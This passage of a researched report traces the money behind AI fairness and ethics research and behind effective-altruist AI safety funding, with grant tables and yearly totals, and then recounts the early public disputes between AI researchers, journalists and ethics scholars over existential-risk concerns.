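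| University of California, Berkeley | $400,000 | Fair and explainable decision systems |
| GovAI | $250,000 | Surveys of opinion about AI |
| FAT/ML, through Cornell University | $166,714 | Annual conference |

The two host institutions received 62 per cent of the money, and only part of the total paid for fairness research. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, the first round of grants focused on the media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. Several later grants went to studies of fake news. In one Media Lab project, the Moral Machine, researchers asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. So $27 million is a reasonable figure for AI ethics in a broad sense, but far too high for the kind of work that researchers presented in Montreal.

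The smallest grant in the table may have done the most to make fairness research a separate field. The Cornell team told the evaluators that the grant let them turn a small annual workshop, attached to machine-learning conferences, into a separate conference. They also abandoned a planned annotated bibliography of the subject because so many papers appeared in the first year. Recipients have good reason to speak well of a funder, and only 8 of the 37 organisations the evaluators surveyed responded. But the dates are consistent with the Cornell account, since the first separate conference came thirteen months after the donors announced the fund.

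This is close to the modest version of the funding claim about AI safety, but the donors here were Hoffman, Omidyar and the Knight Foundation.

### Conference sponsors and company salaries

The conference also raised money every year from sponsors. FAT* named its first funders in the press release for 2018. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) lists the sponsors for 2019 and 2021.

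| Year | Companies | Foundations and other bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Facebook Research, Google, H2O.ai | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, MacArthur |
| 2019 | DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Spotify, Twitter | Ford, Knight, Luminate, MacArthur, Open Society, Schmidt Futures |
| 2021 | DeepMind, Facebook AI, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Twitter | Ford, Luminate, MacArthur, Sloan, Vector Institute |

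The lists do not show how much each sponsor paid. The highest suggested contribution in 2019 was $75,000, according to ACM FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*. If all eleven sponsors had paid that much, the total would have been $825,000. Companies also held events alongside the 2020 conference in Barcelona. Facebook gave a reception, and Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop for a fair where activist groups, including the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, ran stalls and workshops.

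Salaries probably mattered more than sponsorship, because one senior researcher costs a company more in a year than the top sponsorship level. Crawford and Whittaker were among several researchers in the field who worked for companies. ACM FAccT's *ACM FAT\* 2019 Committees* lists the sociologist danah boyd, a general co-chair of the 2019 conference, under Microsoft Research. Solon Barocas, the workshop's co-founder, later became a principal researcher at Microsoft's New York laboratory while holding a post at Cornell, according to a conference's *Keynote Speakers* page. Google employed Gebru and Mitchell to lead its ethical-AI team. Young and colleagues found that at least nine members of the conference's steering committee listed a technology company as their affiliation.

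Companies do not publish what they pay individual researchers, so their total spending on AI ethics research is unknown. It is also unclear how much of each salary to count, since a researcher may spend part of their time on the company's products.

### Objections to company money, and the replies

Researchers in the field complained about this dependence on corporate money well before they made effective altruism their main target. In 2018 a group from Cardiff and Amsterdam withdrew from a privacy conference because the surveillance company Palantir was sponsoring it, and others started the Funding Matters campaign to press computing conferences to set rules for sponsors. In 2020 Access Now, a digital-rights group that the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative supported, left the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had launched in 2016 to develop good practice.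 Access Now said it had seen no evidence that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.

FAccT suspended Google as a sponsor in early 2021. Gebru had lost her job at Google the previous December, and in February the company fired Mitchell, a programme co-chair of that year's conference. The suspension came a little over a week later, according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*. Michael Ekstrand, who helped run sponsorship, told Times Higher Education, in *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*, that the pause was in the best interests of the community while the organisers reviewed their policy. DeepMind, which belonged to the same corporate group as Google, remained a sponsor.

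Young, Katell and Krafft made the most detailed case the following year, comparing company-funded AI ethics with tobacco companies' funding of health research. The tobacco companies could support scientists whose questions posed no threat to them, such as whether cancer ran in families, so they did not need to dictate results. Reviews of drug trials have also found that company-funded trials tend to favour the company's product, even when the methods are sound.

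Their main example from FAccT was a 2021 paper by Christo Wilson and colleagues about Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants. Its software gives applicants tasks and scores them by how closely they resemble employees the employer considers successful. Wilson's team found that the software met the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines, under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If 50 of every 100 men pass, for example, at least 40 of every 100 women should pass.

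Pymetrics had paid Wilson's university and set the limits of the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. Pymetrics then advertised the product as "independently audited". Young and her co-authors also objected that the test was too narrow, because it left out most questions about employers' power over applicants. Wilson was on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper.

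The auditors had disclosed most of this in their paper, which described the funding and the limits on the audit and stated that Pymetrics had not changed the methods or results. Young and her co-authors replied that disclosure in the final version came too late to inform the reviewers. FAccT hid authors' names during review and did not yet require full funding statements at that stage. The conference introduced more detailed disclosures in 2022, and the critics proposed a public register of funding for all computing research.

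In ACM FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, the organisers argue that sponsors' money keeps the conference open to people who could not otherwise afford it, such as doctoral students and scholars from poorer countries. Sponsors pay into a general fund and have no say over papers, speakers or committees. If at least two members of the steering committee object to a proposed sponsor, the whole committee votes. These rules can stop a company from buying a place on the programme, but they do not address the objection about salaries, which is that people who depend on a company may avoid some questions without being told to. One respondent to Laufer and colleagues' survey said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research".

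Supporters of working with companies can also point to results. Oxford researchers with a grant from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative devised a test for bias, and Amazon credited the researchers and built the test into a product for its cloud customers. Gebru was working at Microsoft Research when she and Buolamwini published "Gender Shades", which exposed failures in Microsoft's own face software. The strongest evidence against working with companies is Gebru's dispute with Google over the language-model paper, less than three years later.

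There is less evidence about how often company money changes results. VentureBeat cites an analysis that found nearly 60 per cent of researchers at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies, but that figure does not measure how the money affected their work. In medicine, researchers can estimate a sponsor's effect from hundreds of comparable drug trials, but fairness research has no equivalent. The critics of FAccT have a well-documented case and testimony from members of the field, which justify concern but do not show that companies control the field.

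### Foundation money since 2022

According to its own account of its funding, the AI Now Institute became independent of the university in mid-2022 and no longer takes company money, only foundation grants. In June 2024 its supporters were the Ford, Mozilla and Open Society foundations, Omidyar Network and Luminate.

In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve the public. That is more than twenty times what the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative awarded. The first grants, in 2026, came to more than $18 million, including $500,000 for AI Now's policy research, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Most of the $500 million is still only pledged, and it covers a much wider subject than fairness.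 Even so, AI ethics now has committed donors on a scale it lacked in 2022, when Gebru accused effective altruists of setting the research agenda.

### Did effective altruists pay for any of it?

Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried do not appear among the donors to the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, the sponsors of the conference in 2018, 2019 and 2021, or the funders that AI Now has named. The closest link on the sponsor lists is OpenAI, which sponsored the conference in 2021 and had earlier received a grant from Open Philanthropy for AI safety. But by 2021 OpenAI was selling access to its models, and the conference was several years old.

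Effective altruists may have paid for fairness research that these lists leave out. A grant to a university laboratory or a single researcher would not appear on them, but it should appear in Open Philanthropy's public grants database. The question remains open until someone searches that database for the field's early researchers and institutions.

Some AI ethics funding went to the existential-risk side. GovAI, which had begun inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford, received $250,000 from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative to research what AI experts and the public thought about the technology and its governance. The people who chose the initiative's grants between 2017 and 2019 therefore seem to have regarded GovAI's work as part of their own subject.

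## When did effective-altruist money reach AI, and how much was it?

Only two organisations did much AI safety work before 2015. One was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005 and where GovAI was first based. The other was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Both are older than the effective altruism movement, and their first funding came from other sources.

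Most of FHI's early funders were not thinking about AI. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by a former member of staff, about 60 per cent of FHI's income up to 2016 came from an Oxford school that James Martin, a writer on computing, had paid to set up. About 20 per cent came from the insurer Amlin, which wanted to know whether insurers that all rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together. Private donors gave the remaining 20 per cent. FHI turned to AI around 2011, while Bostrom was writing a book on existential risk whose chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. It hired its first two technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

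Individual donors kept MIRI going. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, helped pay for its annual Singularity Summit, a conference about superhuman AI, from 2006. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists lifetime totals of $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 for Tallinn. Both men are on Gebru's list of billionaires, but Thiel was funding the conference several years before the Centre for Effective Altruism opened. Funding later grew much larger, and *Top Contributors* lists $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

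Sebastian Farquhar estimated that the two institutes spent $1.75 million on AI safety between them in 2014. He wrote the estimate for the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, and it now appears as AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The number is lower than their combined budgets. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by GiveWell, the charity evaluator that co-founded Open Philanthropy, gives MIRI's revenue for 2014 as $1,237,557 and FHI's budget for 2013 as about $1 million. Farquhar counted money when an organisation spent it, not when it received it, and he left out spending unrelated to AI.

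### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new volunteer-run organisation in Boston, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. It also published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Leading researchers at Facebook and Microsoft signed the letter, as did the founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research. He explained that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed with them, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015).

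FLI invited proposals and planned to spend $6 million of Musk's gift on the first round. Musk had required it to pay out the money at $2 million a year for three years. Around 300 teams applied, asking for nearly $100 million in total.

Open Philanthropy's staff had been at the conference, and in March they named AI a priority within their programme on global catastrophes. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), they then read the applications with help from Dario Amodei, at the time an outside adviser and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and decided that $6 million would not cover all the good ones. In May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. They attended the selection meeting in late June and calculated that it would take another $1,186,000 to fund every proposal that the panel rated among the strongest.

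On 1 July 2015 FLI announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates Open Philanthropy's award to August 2015. The award was $1.186 million, or about 17 per cent of the round.

The grant changed the outcome for a minority of the projects. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), the staff estimated that about eight of the 37 had been below the line for funding before the offer, though they thought FLI might have funded some of those anyway by cutting other grants. Amodei probably had some influence. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round of judging, the panel advanced 10, and four eventually won grants.

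The other 83 per cent came from Musk, who was not giving on the movement's behalf, though critics who add up effective-altruist spending on AI can easily include it. He cited the opinion of AI researchers as his reason for donating. A year later Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, described Musk as a separate large funder whose attention had moved to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's original plan to reduce risk by distributing AI widely.

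The movement's members did help to distribute Musk's money, however. Tallinn was one of FLI's founders, and Daniel Dewey of FHI helped to run the round before taking a job at Open Philanthropy. By Open Philanthropy's count, eight of the grants went to people or organisations in the effective-altruist community. Effective altruists influenced where $7 million went but gave $1.2 million, so crediting them with the whole round overstates their contribution about sixfold.

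GiveWell also disclosed ties between the funder's staff and the applicants. MIRI had submitted two proposals, and Luke Muehlhauser, its head until recently, had become a GiveWell analyst. His successor at MIRI shared a house with two other analysts. Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision, had worked at FHI and was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had also applied. Critics can reasonably see a risk of favouritism in these ties, but they also suggest that people from the institutes brought concern about AI to the donors before the donors gave the institutes much money.

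### What the 37 projects were about

The project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* cover much more than extinction. Many of the technical projects dealt with how a system could learn what people want. Owain Evans pointed out that programs which infer people's preferences from their behaviour usually assume that people choose well, so a program that watched somebody procrastinate would infer that they didn't want to finish the job. Thomas Dietterich proposed systems that detect unfamiliar situations and ask a human for help. Manuela Veloso wanted AI systems to explain their decisions.

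Other projects were in law, ethics and economics. Peter Asaro studied who should be liable when an autonomous system breaks the law or injures someone. Vincent Conitzer's team combined computer science, philosophy and psychology to build a program that could make plausible moral judgements based on rights, promises and motives as well as consequences. Heather Roff worked on keeping weapons under human control, and Michael Webb studied the economic effects of AI. Moshe Vardi received $69,000 for an event on the future of work.

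The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. Seth Baum proposed to estimate the probabilities of the different ways people might build a superintelligent machine, and of what might follow. Two grants of about $100,000 each paid for training in reasoning skills.

Early safety funding came closest to the subjects of the fairness workshops in FLI's call for proposals, which included the question of how to protect privacy as AI got better at interpreting surveillance footage and shopping habits. But GiveWell's summary of the topics in the call does not include discrimination, the main subject of the Montreal workshop a few weeks earlier. At the announcement, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, made a distraction argument of his own, saying the danger of the film *Terminator* was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

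Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about the policy projects than about the technical ones. In its 2017 review, it said it would probably not have funded any of the six policy and strategy projects directly, though it had looked at them only briefly and had little confidence in this judgement. It had also become more worried that some applicants were applying the label "AI safety" to work they would have done anyway. If so, grants could make the field look larger without changing what researchers studied.

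The average project received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected to pay for one graduate student. The recipients still reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or took part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy credited the round with making AI safety seem a more legitimate subject to researchers in neighbouring areas, but thought its own money had contributed little to this, because the round would have gone ahead without it.

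### What Open Philanthropy did in 2016

The FLI grant of August 2015 seems to have been Open Philanthropy's first for AI, although people often date its arrival in the field to 2016. In September 2016, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* called it "the latest funder" to take up the problem. Open Philanthropy gave AI higher priority that year. In May, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority for the year, mostly in the sense that senior staff would spend their time on it.

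Karnofsky judged causes by how important a problem is, how neglected it is, and whether money can help to solve it. He considered AI important because he thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that somebody would develop "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changed the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh the low probability.

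He was most worried about deliberate misuse of very powerful systems and about accidents in which a system pursues the wrong goal. He was less likely to fund work on unemployment and inequality, because those problems would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract other funders. He mentioned surveillance and drones as important in themselves and as starting points for thinking about later misuse. He also wrote that the catastrophic risks he had in mind did not apply to the AI systems that existed then.

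Karnofsky's reasoning explains why one of the richest funders interested in AI showed little interest in the work at FAT/ML. A funder that looks for the largest possible catastrophe, and for problems that other donors neglect, will tend to pass over work on biased credit scores even if it agrees that the scores are unjust. Karnofsky did not dismiss present harms or mention fairness researchers as rivals.

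In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years for a research centre under Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard textbook on AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) dated the announcement to 29 August. Open Philanthropy wrote in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* that it wanted to establish AI safety as a field, and that successful efforts to establish fields had commonly included funding new academic centres. Russell already had smaller sums, including about $340,000 from FLI and $280,000 from an American defence research agency, but Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantially more.

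Of all the early grants, this one best supports the claim that money turned a disagreement into separate fields, because Open Philanthropy said it was building a field. But the grant's design is evidence against the claim. Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre at a major university would make safety a recognised part of mainstream AI research, and it was trying to end the isolation of people like Yudkowsky from computer scientists. Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant does not mention the researchers who were then studying bias.

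In the same year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. It also gave FLI $100,000 for its general work, which included a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons. With the 2015 grant, these awards total about $7.3 million. In January 2017, the $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund was well over three times as large as the AI grants described so far from the biggest effective-altruist funder.

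### OpenAI and the larger grants from 2017

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, at $10 million a year for three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work.

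Open Philanthropy justified making this grant so much larger than its others by arguing that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable. It also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

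Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI as larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the money mattered less to OpenAI than having a respected donor vouch for it as a safety organisation. Gebru later made a similar complaint, that effective altruists helped to start the race for bigger models. The grant is good evidence for part of that complaint, because the movement's main funder knowingly supported a laboratory whose chief business was building more powerful AI. But OpenAI had been running for more than a year by then, and the grant was 3 per cent of the $1 billion that its founders had announced.

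Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* gives two reasons for the grant. One outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on how a reasoner should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Most of its advisers still doubted the value of MIRI's research.

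FHI received the largest increase relative to its size. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times what the institute's main funders had given it between 2005 and 2016.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | FLI, for its grants round | $1,186,000 | up to 3 years |
| 2016 | FLI, general support | $100,000 | 1 year |
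| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | — |
| August 2016 | Russell's centre at Berkeley | $5,555,550 | 5 years |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 3 years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years |
| 2017 | FHI | £1.6 million | — |
| 2018 | FHI | £13.3 million | — |
| January 2021 | Russell's centre at Berkeley | $11,955,246 | 5 years |

The last row comes from Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The table omits some of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, and grantees did not always spend all the money committed to them. Sandberg reports that Oxford's philosophy faculty had trouble processing FHI's appointments and froze its hiring from 2020. Much of the £13.3 million was still unspent when the university closed the institute in April 2024.

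### Tallinn's fund and the FTX Future Fund

Two newer sources became important after 2018. Tallinn supplies most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has made grants since 2019. The fund has given about $53 million to AI safety, according to Stephen McAleese's LessWrong post *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, updated in January 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes much smaller grants, typically about $25,000, often to individuals who want to retrain or work alone.

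Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt. McAleese estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August, or more than $5 million a month. Open Philanthropy averaged less than $4 million a month in 2023. So for half a year, Bankman-Fried was probably one of the field's two largest donors.

McAleese's estimate stops at the beginning of August because recipients had to return many of the grants made in the last three months before the bankruptcy. The $32 million is therefore a fairly firm figure for what the fund paid out, though the fund had promised more. Bankman-Fried's money also reached the field through his trading firm, Alameda Research, from which MIRI lists $132,226. FTX's collapse affected the movement's reputation as well as its budgets.

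### The totals year by year

No single data series covers the whole period, so the table combines three. It leaves out 2018 to 2021, when several of the large grants above were paying for research.

| Year | Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | AI Impacts | Spending, almost all by MIRI and FHI |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | AI Impacts | Spending by non-profits, universities and companies |
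| 2016 | $6.6 million | AI Impacts | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | AI Impacts | The same, as a forecast from February 2017 |
| 2022 | $32 million | McAleese | FTX Future Fund only, February to August |
| 2023 | about $80 million | McAleese | Grants from three effective-altruist funders |
| 2024 | about $81 million | McAleese | Grants from the same three funders |
| 2024 | $111 million | McAleese | Grants from all funders |
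| 2025 | about $550 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* | Grants from all listed funders |
| 2026 | about $1.8 billion | *AI safety funder bulletin* | Expected grants from all listed funders |

Farquhar's series (the first four rows) measures the cost of work by people who described themselves as working on AI safety, which he defined to include some ethics research. He spread the FLI grants over the years when he thought the teams would spend them, with nothing in 2015 and 37 per cent in 2016. The doubling in 2015 therefore came from growth at MIRI and from the first company researchers.

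By the same rough method, Open Philanthropy was paying for less than a sixth of the field in 2016. If the FLI teams spent 37 per cent of its $1,186,000 that year, that came to about $440,000. Adding all of its 2016 grants to MIRI and FLI brings the total to just over $1 million, compared with the $6.6 million that Farquhar estimated for the field. Other effective altruists also gave to MIRI, so the movement's full share was higher. But in 2016, the year Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority, Musk's gift probably paid for more AI safety research than Open Philanthropy did.

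Farquhar's estimates of company spending are very rough. He assumed that each safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, so his total rose whenever a researcher left a non-profit for DeepMind, even to do the same work. He thought OpenAI had at most one or two people on safety at the end of 2016, which would have added no more than about $450,000. A count of grants would instead include the full $10 million a year that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI from 2017. Switching from his method to a count of grants in that year would show a sudden jump in AI safety spending, most of it money for a laboratory.

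McAleese counts only grants for work on risks from advanced AI, and deliberately leaves out fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation and effects on jobs. His 2023 total combines Open Philanthropy ($46 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($4.3 million). It may count about $3 million twice, because Open Philanthropy also gives to the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's grants rose to $63.6 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fell to $13.2 million, so the three together gave almost exactly as much as in 2023.

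Most of the difference between $81 million and $111 million in 2024 came from outside the movement. The US National Science Foundation supplied about $10 million, through a programme that Open Philanthropy also funded, and OpenAI gave about the same. FLI gave about $5 million, a small part of the $665 million that Weiss-Blatt added to her total. McAleese separately estimates that four companies, including Anthropic and DeepMind, spent about $32 million a year on their own safety teams, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the number of safety staff by an average salary and doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs.

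His totals since each fund began roughly agree with Weiss-Blatt's first estimate of about half a billion dollars, though the two counts cover slightly different periods and recipients. His come to about $431 million: $336 million from Open Philanthropy, $53 million from Tallinn's fund, $32 million from the Future Fund and about $10 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million and its median was $257,000, so most of its total comes from a few large grants.

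The table's totals for 2025 and 2026 are sums of the rows in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people looking for grants. The bulletin calls many of its numbers best guesses and warns that some money may appear in two rows. It lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as giving $400 million for AI safety in 2025, more than six times McAleese's figure for 2024. Part of that increase is probably a difference in counting, since the bulletin includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. It also counts only public grants, which could make its total too low.

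For 2026 they expect Coefficient Giving to give $1 billion to AI safety, about as much as it reportedly gave to all its causes in 2025. They estimate about $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, assuming it directs as much money in the second half of the year as in the first. The ten foundations behind Humanity AI have promised an average of $100 million a year for a much broader set of subjects. That is close to McAleese's total for AI safety in 2024 but less than a fifth of the bulletin's total for 2025.

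Some of the growth now comes from outside the movement. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the bulletin estimates that it will give about $250 million in 2026. The bulletin also estimates that Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, will give $20 million. Without these two funders, the total for 2026 would be about $1.5 billion.

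## When did ethics researchers first attack existential-risk work in public?

The earliest known attack by an ethics researcher came from Kate Crawford in the New York Times in June 2016, a month before the first AI Now symposium. By then, roboticists and AI researchers had been criticising fears of existential risk from AI for almost two years, and a journalist had criticised effective altruists for taking up those fears. Crawford mainly argued that worry about future machines distracts people from present problems, and a professor of robotics had used a version of that argument in 2014.

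### Roboticists and AI researchers

The Guardian ran *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* by Alan Winfield, a professor in Bristol, on 9 August 2014, the same summer that Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Winfield thought the "doomsayers" were wrong and that people could keep control of their machines if they were careful.

By early September Winfield had a second objection. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014) he argued that fear of the singularity, the point at which machines become cleverer than people and escape their control, meant "taking our eyes off other risks" such as climate change and bioterrorism. He asked readers to imagine that somebody might invent faster-than-light travel within a hundred years. After hearing a list of ways to misuse it, he suggested, they would want to stop all research on the subject and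 forget about climate change. Winfield's objection resembles the distraction argument, but neither of the neglected risks he named came from AI.

Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was blunter. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, first posted on his new company's blog on 10 November 2014, he called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" and "an immense waste of time". He wrote that a program that can pick out pictures of cats does not know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He thought the Roomba might have more will of its own than any other robot, yet it could not tell a person from furniture. He argued that a machine that wanted to harm people would have to understand the world, handle tools and outwit its victims, which he expected to take centuries.

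Brooks also cited a study by MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. The study collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's. Many people, whenever they were writing, had put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that nobody knew when it would arrive. That is as good a reason to distrust his own estimate of centuries as it is to distrust predictions that human-level AI will come soon.

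Two people worried about AI answered this kind of criticism the following month in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They said they expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to begin early because they thought it would take several decades, as the response to climate change does. They feared that a capable machine with other goals would destroy humanity as a side effect, not that a machine would wake up and hate people.

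Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, joined the argument that December. According to UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he thought Musk and Hawking had confused intelligence with autonomy. He wrote that expecting an AI system to pursue its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. The best programs at the time could not pass a fourth-grade science test.

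Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the dispute's best-known comparison in a February 2015 interview, now on the site Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The problem might be serious in hundreds of years, but he did not know how anyone could usefully work on it now. He was more worried that machines would take people's jobs faster than they had during industrialisation. Ng made the comparison again on 9 March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

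Like Crawford later, Ng contrasted a present harm of AI with an imagined future one. But he said only that he had better things to do, and did not accuse people who worried about the future harm of drawing attention away from unemployment.

Much of the argument was about who counted as an expert. In May 2015 a guest post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted several people who were. Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with effective altruists, replied on Slate Star Codex with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which listed eminent AI researchers who took the danger seriously.

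Etzioni tried to settle the question with a survey, which he published in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 6 expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 in more than 25 years, and 20 never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

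Stuart Russell, whose new Berkeley centre Open Philanthropy had begun funding a few weeks earlier, was one of the 54. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come but not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Etzioni's survey is relevant to how urgent the problem is, but he counted Russell, one of the best-known people worried about AI, as evidence that experts were not worried.

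Etzioni had also quoted an unnamed AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. On 2 November Etzioni apologised in print and said Bostrom had already accepted his emailed apology.

These critics had financial interests too, which someone could use to explain their opinions about superintelligence. Ng worked for a company that sold AI, and Brooks ran one that made robots. Etzioni's institute depended on the billionaire Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and one of its aims was to counter the message that AI could threaten humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*.

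### A journalist's criticism of effective altruism

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews criticised effective altruists' growing interest in AI. He objected to calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by huge numbers of lives. If the future could hold 10^20 people, an action with one chance in 10^15 of saving them all would save 100,000 lives in expectation, and would look better than almost any other charity. If the chance were one in 10^50, the action would be worthless. Matthews doubted that anybody could tell such tiny probabilities apart, so he thought donors could not use the calculation to decide where to give.

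*A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, posted by a member of the movement on its forum, pointed out that Yudkowsky had himself described the problem of tiny chances and enormous rewards as an unsolved puzzle, not a reason to give. It also denied that the case for AI safety relied on such numbers, because Matthews had given no argument that the chance of doing useful research was even below one in a hundred. This fairly answers the point about precision, but a donor would still want to know why the chance should be as high as one in a hundred.

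Matthews criticised effective altruism by name about ten months before Crawford's article, but he was a journalist, and the dispute was about how the movement should choose its causes.

### Crawford's article of June 2016

Crawford studied the social effects of technology at Microsoft Research and had ties to the fairness workshops. Her list of 2016 publications includes a paper for that year's FAT/ML workshop with Solon Barocas, who co-founded the series, and Hanna Wallach, who spoke at the first workshop. Other people from the workshops may have made similar attacks earlier, in talks or on social media, so the first attack came no later than her article but could have come before it.

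The New York Times published Crawford's *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016) on the weekend of 25 and 26 June. Crawford began with Musk's and Bostrom's warnings about the singularity, which she said "have attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She called this "hand-wringing" and "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI in use. She wrote that discrimination was already getting into the software that sorts people at work, at home and in the courts. One of her examples was the risk scores for criminal defendants that ProPublica had investigated the month before.

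She then wrote that the loudest voices in the debate about superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that perhaps the greatest threat they could imagine was a machine that would replace them as the "apex predator". For people who already faced bias, she argued, the threats were already real.
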